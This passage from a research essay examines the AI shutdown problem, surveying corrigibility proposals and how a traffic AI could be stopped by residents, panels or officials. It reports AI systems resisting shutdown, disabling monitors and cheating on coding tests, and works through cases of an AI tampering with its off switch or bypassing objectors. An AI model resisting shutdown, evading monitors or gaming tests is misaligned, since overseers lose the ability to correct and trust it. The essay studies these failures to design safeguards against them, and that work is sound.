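This method doesn't work if the AI is certain of the aggregate or if it corrects its own beliefs. The AI could compare its forecasts for earlier plans with the results and discover that its readings were far more accurate than its designers had led it to believe.

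### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI a reason to wait that doesn't depend on what it believes about people's utility. The AI's five objectives, in order of priority, are waiting for the person's decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. It scores +1 on the first objective if it waits and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. The AI maximises the weighted sum of its scores on all five, with weights running from α₁ for waiting to α₅ for the task.

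In an ordinary sum, a big enough gain on the task could outweigh the loss from not waiting. The paper rules this out by keeping the task's utility between −B and B and requiring that

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

An AI that acts instead of waiting loses 2α₁. In return, it could gain at most 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from avoiding side effects and 2Bα₅ from the task. Dividing these amounts by two gives the condition. Two similar conditions keep the task from outweighing truthfulness and caution. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the AI then waits whenever it can.

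An AI that is certain of the aggregate would also wait. *The Oversight Game* describes the framework as not requiring uncertainty about preferences. Theorem 1 also holds both when the person sometimes makes mistakes and in the cases from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* where giving the person more information made the AI defer less.

When an AI adds up many people's utilities, the bound B grows with the number of people, so it needs care. Suppose a designer keeps only the first and last objectives, counts each unit of utility as 1, and assumes that no plan changes average utility by more than 10 units. For a neighbourhood of 100 households, B is 1,000, so a weight of 1,001 on waiting is enough. If the same AI managed the whole region, it would lose 2,002 by bypassing a resident but would expect to gain 4.6 million, so it would bypass her. An AI that maximised the average instead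 of the total would avoid this problem, because B would stay at 10 however many people it served.

The paper proves that an AI can be obedient without being beneficial, or the reverse. Its proof that the AI does no harm on average assumes that shutdown is safe and that the person stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown by the AI's task objective. A resident who presses the off switch only in her own interest doesn't meet the second assumption. Suppose the AI is certain that a plan has an average value of −1. The AI in the original off-switch game would shut itself down, but in the single-round game the AI loses points for doing so, so it proposes the plan anyway. A random resident approves the plan 46% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.46 per person.

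The paper extends its result to many rounds and to AIs that create other AIs, but the conditions it states are strict. Let γ be the value the AI puts on the next round relative to the current one. The smallest of three safety margins, which is less than α₄, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that is itself more than 4α₄. This is possible only if γ is below one-ninth, so a traffic AI that planned even a few rounds ahead would not meet the conditions.

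*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for a ranking that no finite gain on the task can overcome, which would remove the need for a bound. It also argues that the AI must prefer to shut down if the person orders it to, and to continue if she doesn't. The paper acknowledges that an AI would find this preference about shutdown hard to learn from data about preferences.

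Telling a language model that shutdown comes first doesn't guarantee that it will rank shutdown first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. After an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but was still 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. In a later test by researchers at DeepMind, explaining exactly how to shut down eliminated the avoidance in three leading models, so unclear instructions may account for much of it.

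### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that, under some plausible conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do so. An AI that is certain its plan is good, and that shutdown would end the plan, has this preference.

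Thornley also proves that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference of this kind. This theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, even if only as equally good. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't meet this condition. They would have preferences between trajectories (possible lives of the AI, from start to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

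This is different from a tie. If running for one day and running for two were exactly tied, any small improvement to the second day would make the AI prefer to keep running, but under Thornley's proposal no improvement would, however large. He compares this to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still picks at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

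Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an AI maximises expected utility while ignoring how its choices affect the chance of shutdown at each moment. Suppose residents are 50% likely to shut the traffic AI down tonight. Tampering with the switch would cut the chance to 1% but use up 1 unit of utility. The AI's work is worth 2 units if it stops tonight and 10 if it runs through tomorrow. An ordinary AI would tamper, because it expects 8.92 units from tampering and 6 from leaving the switch alone. Thornley's AI considers the two shutdown times separately. If it stops tonight, it gets 1 unit with tampering and 2 without. If it runs through tomorrow, it gets 9 with tampering and 10 without. It leaves the switch alone because tampering is worse in both cases.

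This reasoning doesn't depend on how certain the AI is. Thornley argues that the method would work with almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, even if the AI cared only about making paperclips. He expects training an AI this way to be easier than fully aligning it, because the AI wouldn't have to learn complex human preferences.

However, Thornley's proposal would protect a switch that turns the whole AI off better than it would protect a veto over one decision. If residents can stop a traffic plan without turning the AI off, the AI runs for the same length of time whether or not the plan goes ahead. It can therefore prefer that the plan go ahead, and so have a reason to get around the residents' refusal.

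*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents this way by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agents learn to vary their choices. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible scores in small grid worlds, but he objects that the usefulness score compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the time it had. In his example, an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one chooses at random. Adding coins to the longer game makes the loss from choosing at random as large as one likes. The traffic AI would similarly refuse to spend 1 unit on a backup battery, even if every resident wanted it to keep running through a power cut.

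### Goals that accept updates

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) also objects that Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is, so it can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were guaranteed. Hudson's method changes the AI's goal so that the AI no longer has a reason to avoid orders to change or shut down.

The AI first gets the ability to refuse such orders without penalty. It then predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused every order. Its new reward for an action is that prediction, plus a small bonus if it accepts orders. It considers only this immediate reward, which already includes the predicted long-run results.

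For example, suppose a traffic plan is worth 100 units if it runs without interruption and nothing if someone stops it. There is a 50% chance of a stop order, and disabling the channel for orders would reduce the value by 5 units. The table shows the AI's four options when the bonus is 1.

| Option | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed and refuse orders | 100 | 100 |
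| Proceed and accept orders | 50 | 101 |
| Disable the channel and refuse orders | 95 | 95 |
| Disable the channel and accept orders | 95 | 96 |

Accepting orders is the worst choice under the original goal, but under the new one the AI does best by proceeding openly and accepting them. The bonus can be tiny because the AI calculates its reward as though nobody will stop it. With Nayebi-style weighting, by contrast, the reward for waiting must exceed anything the AI could gain on its task.

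The method works for an AI that is certain of the pooled preferences, because it doesn't rely on doubt and applies to nearly any goal. Hudson proves that, until an order arrives, the AI performs as well as it would have under its original goal. But designers must make sure that interfering with the channel always leaves the AI worse off. If the AI could disable the channel without any loss, it would have no reason to leave the channel working.

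Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their prompts. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs with the ordinary goal and 1% with the new one. With the new goal they still cheated about 92% of the time, because it changed only how they responded to being stopped. The experiment didn't involve training, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep such a goal.

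Ordinary training might also produce deference. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make correctability stable. Whether the deference would last depends on how well the training carries over to new situations. An AI that was often unsure when it learned to stop might behave differently the first time it was certain.

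### What developers ask of their models

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that an AI agent usually has several principals, such as its developer, the company that deploys it and the person using it. The survey treats whose interests come first as partly a governance question that engineering alone can't settle.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident, perhaps correctly, that resisting would be good, because people don't have the same evidence as Claude and need to be able to trust it anyway. Claude may disagree openly and decline to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage to avoid correction or shutdown. If training produces this kind of deference, it shouldn't fade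 as the AI becomes certain.

Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the users of their products. When they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic justifies this by its responsibility for Claude under current laws and norms, and doesn't claim any special wisdom. This reasoning is closer to Estlund's view that knowing best doesn't give anyone authority than to the off-switch game.

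The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command from OpenAI through developers to users, and forbid models from adopting goals of their own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. This rule doesn't depend on a model being uncertain either. Both companies revise these documents from time to time.

Under either document, a resident who is neither a developer nor a user has no authority to stop a traffic AI. Her objection can give the AI information, but the AI doesn't have to obey her.

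### A switch for everyone

Most of these designs assume that one person gives the order or that people agree. Thornley explicitly assumes that all humans want the same things, but acknowledges that this is false and raises difficult questions.

Suppose instead that each of the ten million residents has a switch and a one-in-a-million chance each day of pressing it by mistake. That produces an average of ten mistaken presses a day. If a single press stops the AI, a day without a mistaken stop will occur only about once in 22,000 days, or 60 years.

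A quorum would prevent nearly all of these stops. If mistakes are independent, 20 or more will happen on the same day about once every 290 days, and 25 or more about once every 58 years. If stopping the AI takes 30 presses in one day, mistakes alone will stop it about once every 11,000 years.

The table compares this quorum with the other arrangements for the plan with 4.6 million objectors. Its entries hold if at least 30 of the objectors would press on the same day if they could, and if everyone votes in their own interest.

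| Who can stop the AI | How often mistakes alone would stop it | Chance that residents stop the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any one resident | nearly every day | practically certain |
| 30 residents on the same day | about every 11,000 years | practically certain |
| A majority of all residents | practically never | practically zero |
| A majority of a random panel of 101 | practically never | 21% |
| One official | about every 2,700 years | depends on how she judges it |

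A quorum of 30 therefore solves the problem of mistakes but not the problem that every large plan has losers, because only about one objector in 150,000 has to press for the quorum to be reached. It also gives little protection against mischief. If one person in 100,000 pressed for fun each day, the AI would receive about 110 presses a day and would almost never run.

The same quorum makes it hard for small groups to stop the AI, even if they would lose a great deal. A household whose only entrance opens onto the new route would need 29 other people to press on the same day, and that many would press by mistake only about once in 1.3 million days. Twenty objectors who press together would succeed about 54% of the time, because that is how often at least ten other people press by mistake. Thirty objectors who press on different days would usually fail.

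Counting presses by street would leave out fewer people. If each street has 200 residents, there are 50,000 streets. Three mistaken presses on the same street on the same day would then happen about once every 41,000 years, so a quorum of three neighbours would filter out mistakes better than a quorum of 30 across the region. But it would let three people stop a plan for ten million, unless their presses affected only their own street.

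These figures depend on people making mistakes independently. A false news report or a badly designed button could cause thousands of people to press at once, and a small quorum would not filter out those presses.

### Votes, panels and offices

A majority vote would not protect the 4.6 million objectors, though it may have authority over the AI for the reasons Estlund gives. Voting is also slow, so it works better for deciding whether a plan should start than for stopping one that has begun to do damage.

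The AI could also try to win the vote by misleading people. The truthfulness objective in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* addresses part of this problem, since an AI that ranks honesty above its task can't lie to get a plan approved. It could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to emphasise.

A random panel can meet faster than the whole region can vote, and its members have time to study the plan and hear from the people it would harm. If they judged only by their own interests, a panel of 101 would reject the plan 21% of the time and a panel of 1,001 about 0.6% of the time. The AI loses less by deferring to the larger panel, but both give an objector little direct power, since her chance of being on the smaller one is about one in 99,000. Panels are most useful when all the AI's readings may contain the same error. Even a group of about 130 can then be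 worth deferring to. Someone other than the AI has to draw the names, because the AI could otherwise choose people who would approve.

A designated official can act at once. Everyone knows who is responsible for the switch, and the AI's designers have to protect only one channel for orders. Anthropic's constitution has a similar arrangement, but it gives the final say to a company's processes instead of one person. An official can protect a single household that would lose 50 units, which a majority would probably not do. But she can also ignore that household, and if she fails to act, nobody else can stop the AI.

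Hudson warns that an AI that accepts updates could serve the private interests of whoever sends them. He suggests limits on who may send updates and what they may change, backed by voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. An office that can only stop the AI is safer in this respect than one that can also give it new goals.

The AI needs a separate reason to obey an official or a panel, because adding up everyone's preferences gives very little weight to the few people who hold the switch.

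### Can a group give an order?

When one person gives an AI conflicting orders, the latest usually replaces the earlier ones. Applying the same rule to a group would give control to whoever spoke last. Suppose six members of a residents' committee tell the AI to continue, and then a seventh tells it to stop. Under this rule the AI would stop, but it would have continued if the seventh member had spoken first.

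The committee therefore needs a rule for which messages belong to the same decision, as an election has a polling day, and another for how to combine them. It also needs a rule for when a later decision overrides an earlier one. If residents approve a plan by vote on Monday and 30 of them press their switches on Tuesday, the AI has to know which result is binding. One person's wishes can also change from day to day, but she can usually settle the matter by saying what she wants now.

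With these rules in place, a group can act as a principal, at least for stopping an AI. A stop switch offers only two outcomes, so majority preferences can't form a cycle. If a committee had to choose among three or more plans, a cycle could lead it to keep changing its order to the AI without any member changing their mind.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that the AI waits, and that proof doesn't depend on how the person reaches her decision, so a vote could take her place. The proof of net benefit wouldn't carry over so easily, because an AI that obeys the vote could still carry out a plan that does more harm than good. If a plan gave 99 households 3 units each and took 500 from another, a majority would approve it and the neighbourhood would lose 203 units in total.

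### Stopping in stated circumstances

Designers could also limit when the AI has to stop. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires an AI to shut down on request, and not to prevent such requests, only in specified circumstances. Different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different situations, he says. He focuses on cases where the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and argues that researchers haven't yet shown that it would be hard to make an AI stop in those cases.

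Thorstad argues that an urgent request should make the AI think a catastrophe is more likely. This wouldn't help an objector to the traffic plan, because the AI already expected millions of people to object. He also argues that an AI may care about respecting a request once someone has made it. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI with that kind of preference could stop for an objector even if it learned nothing new from her request.

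A traffic AI could follow different rules for different risks. Any resident might be able to stop it when someone is in immediate danger, while 30 residents together could pause a plan for a day so that an official could review it. If the plan's benefits are spread evenly over ten years, the region would lose about 2,700 units from a one-day pause. It would lose an expected 4.6 million units if one random resident decided the whole plan. Residents could still block the plan by pausing it every day, so the rules would have to limit how often they could pause it.

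If the AI decides which circumstances apply, its confidence can undermine the arrangement, because an AI that is sure its plan is safe may conclude that nobody is in danger and that it needn't stop. The residents' right to stop the AI is more secure if that right depends on facts other people can check, such as the number of presses or whether the plan is still in its first month.
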